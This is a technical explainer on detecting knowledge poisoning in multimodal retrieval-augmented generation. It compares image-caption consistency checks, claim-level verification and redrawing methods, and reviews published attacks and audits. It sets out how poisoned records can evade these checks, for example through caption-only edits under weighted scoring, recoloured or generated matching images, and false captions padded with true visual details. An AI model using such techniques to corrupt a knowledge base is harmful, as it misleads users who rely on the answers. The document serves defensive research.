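# Checking retrieved images against their captions and queries to detect poisoning

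## How image-text retrieval works and which disagreements can be checked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents and passes what it finds, together with the user's question, to a language model that writes the answer. Multimodal RAG extends the search to images. A shopping assistant may use product photographs and their descriptions, and a radiology assistant may use X-rays and doctors' reports on them. RAG lets a model use facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. However, anyone who can add an entry to the store gains some influence over the answers. Security researchers call the abuse of that influence knowledge poisoning.

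One family of defences checks whether an image matches its caption, or whether either matches the query. What these checks can detect depends on how the system retrieves entries and uses them in an answer. Below, "knowledge base" means the store the system retrieves from, and "record" means one entry in it, an image with a caption. "Caption" means any text attached to the image, such as a product description, alt text or a medical report.

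### From query to answer

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical pipeline. In its example, a customer types "What colors are available for chairs from the brand Branch?"

Before any question arrives, a retriever turns the contents of every record into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what an image shows or a text means. Most retrievers in this literature are CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or close relatives such as OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models have one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. The system can therefore compare a typed question directly with a photograph.

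The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which depends only on the angle between two embeddings and ranges from −1 to 1. The text encoder embeds the question, and the system ranks the records by their similarity to that embedding and keeps the closest few. Some systems then rerank these candidates. In the pipeline of Ha and colleagues, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) receives each candidate with the question and a prompt asking whether the image is relevant. The model's probability for the word "Yes" becomes the new score, and the pipeline keeps only the top one or two records. The generator, also a vision-language model, then writes an answer from the question and those records.

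Systems differ in two ways that matter for defence. First, the query may include a picture. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who sends a photo of the White House and asks which building it is. Second, the generator may not receive the retrieved images. The prompt template in *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lists only the captions of the retrieved records, each cut off at 300 characters, alongside the user's question and query image. In a system like that, a doctored photograph in the knowledge base can help a record get retrieved, but any false statement has to be in the caption.

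### Three ways of scoring a record

A text query has an embedding q, and each record has an image embedding i and a caption embedding c. The simplest rule is image-only scoring, which ranks records by cos(q, i). Ha and colleagues use this rule. The caption doesn't affect the ranking, although a reranker or generator may use it later.

Weighted-sum scoring uses both parts:

score = α cos(q, i) + (1 − α) cos(q, c)

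*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) assumes that a record's score is α times its image similarity plus (1 − α) times its caption similarity, where α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the caption has no effect, but at any lower value an attacker can raise the score by editing only the caption. For example, suppose α is 0.5 and a record has an image similarity of 0.30 and a caption similarity of 0.70, so it scores 0.50. If an attacker rewrites the caption to echo the likely question and the caption similarity rises to 0.90, the record scores 0.60.

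*Benchmarking Composed Image Retrieval for Applied Earth Observation* (2026) notes that an equally weighted average can still favour one score, because similarities within one medium (image to image) often lie on a different scale from similarities across media (text to image). Some systems, such as the one in *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026), normalise the two scores before adding them. Multiplying the scores instead lowers the ranking of candidates that match well on one and badly on the other.

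The remaining rule is fused scoring, which gives each record a single embedding. *DSPrompt* (Liu and colleagues) adds the image and caption embeddings and rescales the sum to length one. *UniIR* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general form with learned weights. When the query and record each contain an image and a text, the score expands into four terms: query image with record image, query text with caption, query image with caption, and query text with record image. An increase in any of these terms can raise the record's rank. *UniIR* also describes feature-level fusion, in which extra network layers mix image and text before the final embedding is computed. An index built this way holds no separate image and caption embeddings, so a defender who wants to compare the image with its caption has to encode each again separately.

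It would be natural to expect fused scoring to penalise a record whose halves do not match. The algebra points the other way. If i and c each have length one, the length of their sum is √(2 + 2 cos(i, c)), and the fused score for a text query is

[cos(q, i) + cos(q, c)] / √(2 + 2 cos(i, c))

If the image's and caption's similarities to the query stay fixed and their sum is positive, the score rises as the image and caption become less similar to each other, because the score's denominator shrinks. Ranking therefore can't replace a consistency check, even when it uses both the image and the caption.

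### What poisoning requires and what the attacker controls

To succeed, a poisoned record must be retrieved and must change the answer. Liu and colleagues formalize both conditions in *Poisoned-MRAG*. For retrieval, the poisoned record must be more similar to the target query than every clean record is. This is stricter than an attack needs, since a system that retrieves three records also passes the third-ranked one to the generator. For generation, the generator must produce the attacker's chosen answer when given only the query and the poisoned record. In practice, the generator usually receives other records too, and clean ones may outweigh the poisoned one.

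The image can get a poisoned record retrieved while the text carries the misinformation. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on a retriever that compares images with images, with the misinformation placed in the report that accompanies the image. The caption doesn't always have to be false. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, and a record with an accurate but irrelevant caption can cause a wrong answer by displacing the record that held the right one.

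Platforms differ in how much of a record an attacker can write. Edemacu and Shokri consider shops and news archives that curate their images but let sellers, staff or the public write the text fields. Ju and colleagues instead assume a knowledge base that accepts images and generates its own captions with a captioning model.

| Attacker controls | Plain example | Power to raise the record's rank |
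|---|---|---|
| Caption only | A seller edits the description under a photo that the shop has fixed | None under image-only scoring; grows with the caption's weight otherwise |
| Image only | A contributor uploads a photo and the archive's captioner describes it | Full under image-only scoring; otherwise the image must make up for a caption the attacker did not write |
| Both | A seller creates a new listing with photo and description | Full under all three rules |

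The last column matters most for new records. If an attacker can instead edit a legitimate record that already ranks first for the target question, the attacker starts with that rank, and editing the caption may be enough even under image-only scoring.

Attackers also differ in whether they can see the parameters of the model they are attacking. A white-box attacker can use the parameters to calculate which small pixel changes will move an image's embedding. A black-box attacker, who can't see them, has to work with plausible text and pictures, estimate the effect of changes by trial, or develop the attack on a substitute model.

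### Three agreements, and truth

A defender can compare the image with the caption, the image with the query, and the caption with the query. A consistency check measures how well one or more of these pairs agree and flags the record if the result falls below a threshold.

The pairs are not equally informative. Retrieval has already selected records for their closeness to the query, so comparing a poisoned record with the query again using the same retriever adds little. A query check is more likely to find something if it uses a different model or looks at the half of the record that the ranking ignored (the caption, under image-only scoring). Ranking doesn't compare the image with its caption, which is probably why people check that pair first. But this check misses the case that Ju and colleagues stress, where a caption describes its image perfectly but neither helps answer the question.

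Agreement is also different from truth. A program can measure whether two representations agree using only those representations, but whether they are true depends on the world outside the record. For example, an invented shop sells a desk chair called the Alder, in green only, and a customer asks, "What colour is the Alder desk chair?"

| Record | Image with caption | Image with query | Caption with query | Is the caption true? |
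|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green chair; "Alder desk chair in green" | Agree | Agree | Agree | Yes |
| Green chair; "Alder desk chair in red" | Disagree on colour | Agree | Agree | No |
| Chair recoloured red; "Alder desk chair in red" | Agree | Agree | Agree | No |
| Green chair; "The Alder: ten-year guarantee, ships flat" | Weak | Agree | Partial | Yes |

When the attacker changes only the colour named in the caption, the caption no longer matches the image, but both comparisons with the query come out as before. The picture still shows a desk chair, and the caption still names the Alder and gives a colour. A check has to be sensitive to colour in particular, because the rest of the caption still fits the photograph and one wrong word may barely lower the overall score.

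If the attacker also recolours the photograph, the image, caption and question all agree again. Detecting the fraud then requires evidence from outside the record and the question, such as the shop's stock list or another record of the same chair. Automatic captioning doesn't prevent this. If the attacker uploads only the recoloured photo, the shop's own captioner will most likely generate a false caption that matches it, describing the chair as "red".

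The guarantee notice, by contrast, is true and useful to customers, but a strict image-caption check may flag it because no photograph can show a guarantee. The same goes for prices, dates, makers' names and many other details in captions.

### When a check can run

A check can run when a record enters the knowledge base or when a query retrieves it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly separates defences into layers for the integrity of the knowledge base, for retrieval, and for what happens to the evidence afterwards.

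When a record is stored, no query exists yet, so the system can only compare the image with its caption. It runs this comparison once per record and can quarantine a suspicious one before it affects anyone. Human moderators sometimes do the same check. Liu and colleagues note in *Poisoned-MRAG* that sites such as Wikipedia often review images and descriptions by hand, so moderators there may notice a mismatched pair. However, a storage-time check has to run again after every edit, or an attacker can store a harmless record and change its caption later.

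At query time all three pairs are available, and the check only needs to examine the few records that the retriever returns. However, it adds computation to every query, an objection that Liu and colleagues raise against such defences in *DSPrompt*. The InfoSeek collection, which several poisoning studies use, holds 481,782 records. Checking all of them once takes as much computation as checking three records per query for about 160,000 queries, if each comparison takes the same amount. A busy service would pass that number of queries quickly, but it can store the image-caption results and run only the comparisons that involve the question at query time.

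### Measuring attacks and defences

A check's detection rate is the share of poisoned records that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest records that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both. Because honest records vastly outnumber poisoned ones, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than reviewers can handle. In a knowledge base with 100,000 honest records and 50 poisoned ones, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 45 poisoned records and 5,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

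The poison retrieval rate is the share of queries that retrieve at least one poisoned record. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries that the generator answers as the attacker wants. Neither follows directly from the detection rate, because an attacker can plant several records for one question and needs only some of them to pass the check. If they plant five records and the check catches each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

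Published figures do not always use these definitions, so the same attack success rate may be a stronger result in one paper than in another. Ha and colleagues measure retrieval by the share of poisoned records that the system retrieves. When there are several poisoned records, this can differ from the share of queries affected. For attack success, Liu and colleagues in *Poisoned-MRAG* use a language model to judge whether the answer matches the attacker's target. Edemacu and Shokri check whether the system's answer appears in the poisoned caption, a test that does not in itself require the record to have reached the generator. Ju and colleagues use only queries that the generator gets wrong without retrieval and right with a clean knowledge base. They count an attack as successful when a poisoned record is retrieved and the answer is wrong in any way.

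## Comparing image and caption embeddings

The consistency check that takes the least computation uses the model that already runs the search. It flags a record if the cosine similarity between its image and caption embeddings falls below a threshold. Under weighted-sum scoring, the index already holds both embeddings, so the check adds almost no computation, but under image-only scoring the system also has to encode the caption.

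### Setting the threshold

A similarity of 0.25 means little by itself, so the defender calibrates the check on trusted records. They score a large sample of these, decide what share of clean records they can tolerate flagging, and set the threshold so that this share of the sample scores below it.

Suppose the image-caption similarity scores of clean records in a shop's catalogue follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 0.28 − 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.20, gives a false positive rate of 5%. A poisoned record whose image and caption score 0.30 would pass, since its score is above the clean average. A threshold high enough to catch it would also flag about two thirds of the clean records.

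Calibration on clean data sets only the false positive rate. Clean data can't be used to estimate the detection rate, which depends on where the poisoned scores fall, and the attacker partly controls that.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one encoder to another. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines the filtering of DataComp, a large pool of image-text pairs from the web. The cutoff that kept the top 30% of the pool was 0.281 with one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) and 0.243 with a larger version (ViT-L/14). A shop that switched from the smaller model to the larger one but kept its threshold at 0.281 would reject more of the same records. Product photos and chest X-rays probably need separate thresholds too.

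### From web filtering to poisoning defence

The method comes from building training datasets. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes a collection of about 400 million images with their alt text, the short description a web page attaches to an image. Its builders computed the CLIP similarity of every pair and dropped those below 0.3, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. A later LAION collection of English-language pairs used 0.28. *ReSpec* (2025), a paper on video datasets, calls such filtering common practice and tests cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.3.

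The filter was meant to remove text that had little to do with its image. It wasn't designed to detect deliberately false captions, and it also discards many accurate ones.

Yang, He and colleagues (2023) then tried the same filter on poisoned training data in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They attacked CLIP while fine-tuning it. In one attack, they paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes so that a search for sheep would bring up aeroplanes. Using 125 such pairs, 0.08% of the training data, they moved the highest-ranked aeroplane in a search for sheep from an average of about 48th place to about second.

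Before training, Yang and colleagues used a separate copy of CLIP to score the similarity of each image and its caption. Clean pairs centred on about 0.25 and poisoned pairs on about 0.15 (cosine distances of 0.75 and 0.85 in the paper, where distance is one minus similarity). When they removed every pair below 0.20 and retrained, the aeroplanes fell back to about 49th place and ordinary retrieval hardly got worse. They say the defence works because their own attack mismatches image and text.

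*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) used the same signal without deleting anything. It had a language model list visible features that a caption implies, such as paws for a dog, and measured how well regions of the image matched them. It then gave poorly matched pairs less weight during training. In one test of an attack that paired dog pictures with boat captions, the defence reduced the share of dog images that retrieved a boat caption in the top ten from 82% to about 2.5%.

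These results are now mostly of historical interest. *TraceGuard* (2026), a more recent proposal for filtering training data, criticizes such filters for judging each pair separately when poisoning works through the combined effect of many samples. That objection is weaker for a knowledge base, where one record can change an answer. The more basic problem there is what the similarity score measures.

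### What the score responds to

Even a matching image and caption have a cosine similarity far below 1. Images form one cluster and text queries another in a plot of CLIP embeddings by Ha and colleagues, with a gap between them. A similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, and 0.15, typical of the sheep-and-aeroplane pairs, to about 81 degrees. The check therefore has to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones by a difference of only a few degrees.

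CLIP's training partly explains why the score is so coarse. Lee (2025) points out in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* that the training objective enforces a relative ranking within each batch. The matching caption has to score higher than the others, but its absolute score doesn't matter. Since most of the other captions describe something else entirely, the model can usually rank the right one first by recognising the topic and the main objects. Training therefore does much less to teach it finer distinctions, such as telling three dogs from four.

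A little algebra shows what this means for a false caption. Let i be the image embedding and c the caption embedding, both of length one. If an attacker edits the caption so that its embedding becomes c′, the score changes by

i · (c′ − c)

An edit to the caption therefore lowers the score only if it moves the caption's embedding away from the image's. Even an edit that reverses the caption's meaning may barely move the embedding in that direction.

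Lee measured the effect of such edits on 40,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with five human captions per image. A program replaced one word at a time to make the caption name the wrong object, colour or number. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/16. Its last column is calculated for the invented catalogue above, assuming that every edited record's score falls by the average amount.

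| False detail | Average fall in score | True caption scores higher than false one | Detection rate in the invented catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.037 | 95.5% | 18% |
| Colour | 0.015 | 82.7% | 9% |
| Number | 0.004 | 66.5% | 6% |

CLIP's fairly good results in the third column, especially on objects, come from comparing two captions for the same picture. A check on a stored record has only one caption. In the seller's case, it has only the score of 0.265, which is well within the normal range, and not the 0.28 that a truthful caption would have scored. Since the check also flags 5% of honest records, a detection rate of 6% for false numbers is close to useless. A narrower spread of honest scores would raise all three detection rates, but harmless rewording alone moved the CLIP score by 0.008 on average in Lee's test, twice as much as a wrong number did.

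Newer encoders don't reliably solve this. EVA02-CLIP did somewhat better, with falls of 0.043, 0.021 and 0.010. The base version of SigLIP scored the false captions slightly higher on average, even when the object was wrong. This result is odd for a model that does well on standard benchmarks and may be related to the test set-up, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Relations between objects are even harder to check with similarity scores. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores could pick the right caption when the choice depended on which object was to the left of the other. CLIP was right 49.64% of the time and the newer SigLIP2 49.95%, no better than chance. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle word order and composition also stayed near 50%. An overview in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports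 that CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance on Winoground, a benchmark in which two captions use the same words in a different order.

The encoders do retain information about where objects are in an image. Li and colleagues matched each noun in the caption to the parts of the image it resembled most, computed the average position of those parts, and compared the positions of the two objects. With the same unmodified encoders, accuracy rose to about 90% for CLIP and 92% for SigLIP2. A defender could use this method to check captions that say which object is on the left or right. It wouldn't help with a false colour or price, and the tests used ordinary benchmark images rather than poisoned records.

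Embedding comparisons also handle negation poorly. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models like CLIP typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" practically indistinguishable embeddings. The paper attributes this to a shortage of negated captions in the training data and the use of a single embedding for each image and text, and it finds the problem in large CLIP and SigLIP models too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP got negated attributes right exactly when it got the plain attribute wrong, as would be expected if it ignored the word "not". Confusing "fracture" with "no fracture" would be a serious error in a knowledge base of medical images, though a specialised medical encoder might distinguish them better.

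Extra training helps somewhat. *HANCLIP* (2026) also finds many modern models near chance on queries that depend on negation, and it proposes a family of models built to handle it. On retrieval with negated captions, its version of a small CLIP model raised the total score from 326 to 362 out of a possible 600. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* notes that standard retrieval scores also reward ordinary matching of content, so it's unclear how much of such a gain comes from understanding negation.

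Evidence on names and dates is much thinner. Photographs rarely show either, so the score is probably of little use for checking them. Famous faces are a partial exception because CLIP was trained on many captioned pictures of them, but recognising a person doesn't verify claims about them. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested two captions on Barack Obama's official portrait. The caption that correctly described a former US president scored below LAION's cutoff of 0.3, while one that falsely described an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

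They also tested a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. An accurate caption mentioning an astronaut and the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the flag scored 0.31. Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference to gender bias in CLIP. They may well be right, but the false caption also mentions more of what the picture shows, including the smile and the jumpsuit. An attacker could similarly pad a false statement with true visual details, though two hand-picked portraits can't show how often this would work.

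Edemacu and Shokri looked for the problem in actual poisoned records, in which only the caption was false. They compared the scores of clean and poisoned captions on MultimodalQA (MMQA), a set of questions that require both images and text. The two distributions were nearly identical with every retriever they tried. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help in that case, because any threshold would flag roughly the same share of poisoned records as of clean ones.

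### The MM-PoisonRAG audit

Ha and colleagues also ran the check on MMQA, using more than 50,000 benign samples to set a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. For comparison, they built a second detector that combines perplexity and feature squeezing. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for instance by blurring it, and checks for an unusually large change in a model's output. The detector flags a record if either signal exceeds its threshold, and these thresholds were also set for 5% false positives.

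The audit covered four versions of the attack. The localized poisoning attack (LPA) plants a false record for each targeted question. The globalized poisoning attack (GPA) is meant to spoil the answers to all questions with a few records.

| Attack | What the attacker can see | Records planted | Caught by image-caption check | Caught by combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA-BB | None of the models | 1 per question | 0% | 10.4% |
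| LPA-Rt | The retriever | 1 per question | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPA-Rt | The retriever | 5 in total | 0% | 3.2% |
| GPA-RtRrGen | Retriever, reranker and generator | 1 in total | 0% | 4.0% |

Flagging 5% of records at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones, so a check that catches none does worse than chance. For it to catch none, every poisoned record must score above the lowest 5%.

The strength of the evidence for this depends on the number of records. The MMQA test uses 125 questions, so LPA plants 125 records. Random flagging at 5% would miss all 125 only about once in 600 tries, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The GPA results are much weaker evidence, because random flagging would miss all five GPA-Rt records 77% of the time and the single GPA-RtRrGen record 95% of the time.

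The combined detector's percentages equal 13, 9, 4 and 5 out of 125, which suggests that Ha and colleagues counted results per question, since a detector can't catch 4% of a single record. Only the 13 for LPA-BB stands out from random flagging, which would catch 13 or more about once in a hundred tries and 9 or more about once in six. The image signal doesn't seem to explain the LPA-BB result. LPA-Rt adds small pixel changes of the kind that feature squeezing is supposed to reveal, yet the detector caught fewer of those records than of the unaltered LPA-BB ones.

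### Why the poisoned records passed

Ha and colleagues attribute the zeros to GPA optimising its images toward the region of text embeddings, which brings them close to their captions. This is plausible. GPA moves one image toward the questions as a group, and if text embeddings cluster together, the image will also move close to many other texts, including its own caption.

If that is what happens, GPA records should score unusually high, perhaps far above any honest pair. The audit only looked for low scores. Adding an upper limit might catch these records, but it would also produce some extra false positives or require a looser lower limit. Ha and colleagues argue that simple outlier detection would fail because LPA and GPA leave different traces in the embeddings, but they base this on a plot of the embeddings. An attacker who knew about the upper limit could also stop the optimisation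 sooner to stay below it.

The explanation doesn't cover LPA, which supplies the stronger evidence. In LPA-BB, the attacker uses an image generator to make each picture from the false caption, so the two match without being optimised against any encoder. One of these captions describes the tennis player Virginia Ruzici with a stylish scarf around her neck and a trophy in the background. A scarf and a trophy are easy to draw and easy for CLIP to recognise, whereas benign captions often mention things that no picture shows. LPA-Rt starts from the same pictures and adjusts their pixels slightly to match the question, which is about the same subject as the caption. Few of these pairs are likely to be among the worst-matched 5%. Comparing the similarity scores of the LPA and GPA records with those of the benign samples would test both explanations directly.

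### Attacks the check can still catch

The check should work against attackers who don't match the image to the caption. If their records scored 0.10 lower than honest ones on average, as Yang and colleagues' sheep-and-aeroplane pairs did, the threshold in the invented catalogue would catch about 64% of them. These would include many records that reuse a stock photo under unrelated captions or have captions edited to describe something else. The check would also flag honest mistakes, such as a seller uploading the wrong picture.

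The protection this check gives depends on how the system ranks records. In a separate experiment, Ha and colleagues paired their false captions with blank images or unrelated photographs. The system ranked records by image alone, so it retrieved none of these, and its accuracy changed by no more than a percentage point. The check would mostly have caught records that were already harmless.

With weighted-sum scoring, by contrast, a caption can get a record retrieved despite its image. Suppose image and caption count equally and the best unpoisoned record scores 0.50. A poisoned record with an unrelated photo might have an image similarity of only 0.10, but if its caption repeats the likely question almost word for word and reaches 0.95, the record scores 0.525 and ranks first. The check has a good chance of stopping such a record, which would otherwise reach the generator.

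Attackers can respond by supplying a matching image, which takes little time to generate. Ha and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which took 8.8 seconds per image. Halving the number of denoising steps reduced this to 4.9 seconds, and the attack worked about as well.

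## Describing the image afresh and comparing the content

An embedding check reduces a whole record to one number, which barely changes when a colour or count is false. The alternative is to turn the image into statements, so that a mismatch such as "green" and "red" becomes an explicit contradiction. A model can write a new description of the image, answer questions about it, or redraw it from a description. All three methods take much more computation than comparing two stored embeddings, but the first two can show a moderator which detail is wrong.

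### Captioning the image again

The defender gives the stored image to a captioner and compares the new description with the stored caption. The captioner shouldn't see the stored caption first, because a vision-language model that has just read "red chair" may repeat it.

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. The gap between image and text embeddings no longer matters because both sides are now text. However, "desk chair in red" and "desk chair in green" will probably score as close because they share most of their words. Two accurate descriptions of the same image can also score low if they mention different things. For example, a captioner would describe the Alder desk chair's wheels and white background, while the seller writes about the guarantee.

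An entailment model suits the task better. It classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "a green desk chair" and "desk chair in red", it should output a contradiction. But it returns one label for the whole caption, so one date that the description doesn't mention can change the result from "implies" to "neither", even if everything else matches. Splitting the caption into claims and testing each one avoids this.

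In *MRAG-Suite*, Ji (2025) describes a claim checker of this kind, MM-RAGChecker, for answers from multimodal RAG systems. It splits an answer into claims and labels each one as entailed, contradicted or neutral against up to three retrieved images and three text passages. It judges the images directly, without captioning them first. Ji counts neutral claims as hallucinations. That is reasonable for answers that should rest on the evidence, but applying the same rule to stored captions would flag the guarantee notice, so a defender has to distinguish contradicted claims from neutral ones.

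Working from a description instead of the image loses some information. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured the effect on a judge model by comparing its verdicts from captions with its verdicts from the images themselves, across 12,000 cases with blank or mismatched images. The verdicts agreed in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, when the mismatched image came from the same domain as the right one. The lower figure is more relevant here because poisoned records usually resemble honest ones on the same subject, though neither figure measures how often the judge was right.

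The checker can probably evaluate claims one at a time. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that detect false sentences in image captions, adding the preceding sentences didn't clearly help, and it made one model, Llama-4, produce more malformed replies. But each claim has to make sense alone, so "It comes in red" has to become "The chair is red". The experiments also suggest that combining several detectors can improve results.

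### Sorting the claims in a caption

Suppose a local news archive holds a photograph of a woman in a yellow coat and three firefighters beside a flooded bridge. The caption reads "Mayor Lena Holt with two firefighters at the flooded bridge in Marlow Cross, 12 March." A claim-level check might return this:

| Claim | What the photograph shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is with firefighters | A woman and people in firefighting gear | Confirmed |
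| There are two firefighters | Three | Contradicted |
| The bridge is flooded | Water over the roadway | Confirmed |
| The woman is Mayor Lena Holt | A woman in a yellow coat | Not visible |
| The town is Marlow Cross | No sign or landmark | Not visible |
| The date is 12 March | Nothing that gives a date | Not visible |

The wrong count is a good reason for a moderator to look at the record, although it may be an honest mistake. The last three results give no reason to trust or suspect the record, because the check would have returned the same labels if the woman were a passer-by, the town were somewhere else and the picture were ten years old. An attacker who wants the system to give the wrong date for the Marlow Cross flood only needs to change the date, because the check has nothing to compare it with.

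Some images do contain clues that help check such claims. A road sign may name the town, a model may recognise a landmark or a famous face, and deep snow would make a date in July less likely.

### Real photographs with false captions

Misinformation researchers have studied this problem for years as out-of-context images. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark in Nepali and English, defines these as authentic photographs with captions that take them out of their original context. A poisoner does the same by putting a false caption on an authentic picture.

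The best-known test collection is NewsCLIPpings, from 2021, which *E-FreeM2* (2025) calls the largest benchmark of its kind. It draws on captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Its builders created mismatches by replacing a caption's original photograph with a similar one from an unrelated news event. These mismatches are much harder to detect than ones between unrelated subjects. If a caption about one politician's speech is paired with a picture of another politician at a lectern, a plain description of the picture still fits the caption, even though the picture shows the wrong person.

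*E-FreeM2* uses a balanced test set of 7,264 pairs and reports accuracy separately for mismatched and matched pairs. In a knowledge base, accuracy on mismatched pairs corresponds to the detection rate, and the error rate on matched pairs to the false positive rate. Overall accuracy on a balanced set averages over both kinds of pairs, so detectors with very different false positive rates can have the same score. A detector that catches 99% of mismatched pairs and clears 81% of matched ones has an overall accuracy of 90%, and so does one that catches 81% and clears 99%. With 100,000 honest records, the first would raise 19,000 false alarms and the second 1,000.

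A detector can achieve high accuracy on a benchmark without comparing the image with the caption. *NepOOC-M* found that the text alone was often enough to identify false captions on its benchmark, largely because of how the benchmark was built. A later collection, VERITE, includes controls against such shortcuts. A detector that has learned how a benchmark's false captions tend to read could fail when an attacker writes captions that sound like the true ones in a particular archive.

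Looking outside the record is the more promising way to check names and dates. *NepOOC-M* describes methods that retrieve evidence from the web. If these methods find the flood photograph in a newspaper from another year, they can show that the record's date is wrong, which examining the picture alone would not.

### Asking questions about the image

A captioner may not mention the detail that matters, so a defender can instead take the details from the stored caption and ask about each one. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) describes a procedure that does this, though it was designed for a different problem. PDA (paraphrase, decomposition, aggregation) protects a vision-language model from adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misreads them. For captioning, it checks the model's own caption, which the changed pixels may have made wrong.

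A language model first reduces the caption to five items: the main subject, how many there are, the most important other object, the relation between the two, and the scene. It marks any item the caption doesn't state as "unknown". The language model then writes three to five short questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. Most of the questions allow only the answers "yes", "no" or "unclear". When the caption gives a number, at least two questions test it, such as how many subjects there are and whether there are exactly two.

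In the last step, a matching "yes" supports an item, a contradicting "no" creates a conflict, and an item that gets only "unclear" is unsupported. The language model changes an item only if an answer directly contradicts it or at least two consistent answers point to a specific alternative. Unsupported items stay as they were. The output is a caption, corrected if necessary, and a true-or-false flag for conflict.

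To check a stored record, a defender would replace the model's own caption with the stored one and use the conflict flag instead of the corrected text. If the attacker has changed only the caption, this task is easier than the original in one respect, because nobody has altered the image to mislead the vision-language model.

The five items don't suit a shop, though. From "Alder desk chair in red", the procedure would extract a single chair but not its colour. One of the questions may well be about what the chair looks like, and the answer may be "green". But the final step has no colour item to compare that answer with, so the false caption would probably pass. The defender would have to add items for colour, material and whatever else customers ask about.

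Xu and colleagues measured how far PDA restores correct outputs, rather than its detection rate or false positive rate. On VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the attack cut the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 86.2% to 44.5%, and PDA brought it back to 75.4%. When they also optimised the attack against PDA's random rewording and splitting of the questions, accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%.

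The results for captions, which matter more here, were much weaker. A CLIP-based caption score fell from 0.858 to 0.753 under attack and recovered only to 0.774, regaining a fifth of what it had lost. CLIP responds weakly to details such as the number of objects, so the score may not reflect some of the repairs.

Checking one caption takes about seven to nine model calls: one to produce a detailed description that helps with writing the questions, three to extract the items, write the questions and judge the answers, and three to five to answer the questions. Xu and colleagues timed PDA on an image recognition test. The full version took 15.5 seconds per image, and the model without a defence took 4.5 seconds.

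### Redrawing the image from words

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial input images by turning their captions back into pictures. The model under attack captions the incoming image, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion draws a new picture from that caption. An image encoder then embeds both pictures, and the check flags the original if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. If altered pixels have made the model describe a dog as a plate of pasta, the new picture will show pasta. Fares and colleagues compare the two images, rather than the image and its caption, because image-text scores handle word order poorly.

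An attacker who knows the encoder can adjust the pixels to fool it too, so the method averages the similarity over several encoders. A stronger version picks the image generator and the encoders at random for each image and adds a little random noise to the encoders' parameters.

Fares and colleagues ran each test on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table compares the stronger version of the method with a simpler check that uses CLIP to compare the input image with the text the model wrote about it.

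| Model under attack | Attack | MirrorCheck accuracy | CLIP image-text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, using queries to the model | 99% | 58% |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, using queries to the model | 98% | 57% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, transferred from another model | 90% | 56% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 85% | 52% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transferred from another model | 67% | 51% |

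The CLIP check does little better than guessing, perhaps because some of these attacks push the image's embedding toward the false description. MirrorCheck does far better on most models, but its accuracy depends heavily on which model writes the text. In one configuration, under the same kind of attack, the scores of clean and attacked images differed by more than 0.2 for BLIP-2 but only about 0.08 for MiniGPT-4.

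There is little evidence that the defence works against attackers who know about it. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attack optimised to evade the whole pipeline, and accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders, but they used only ten image-target pairs. A detector that missed a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

The original MirrorCheck does not use stored captions. It would be of some use where the knowledge base captions uploaded images automatically, since it could reveal images that had misled the captioner. It would miss images like those of Ju and colleagues, whose pixel changes leave the generated caption correct. It would probably also miss images like those in *Vis-Poison* (2026), which mislead through edits that a captioner could describe accurately.

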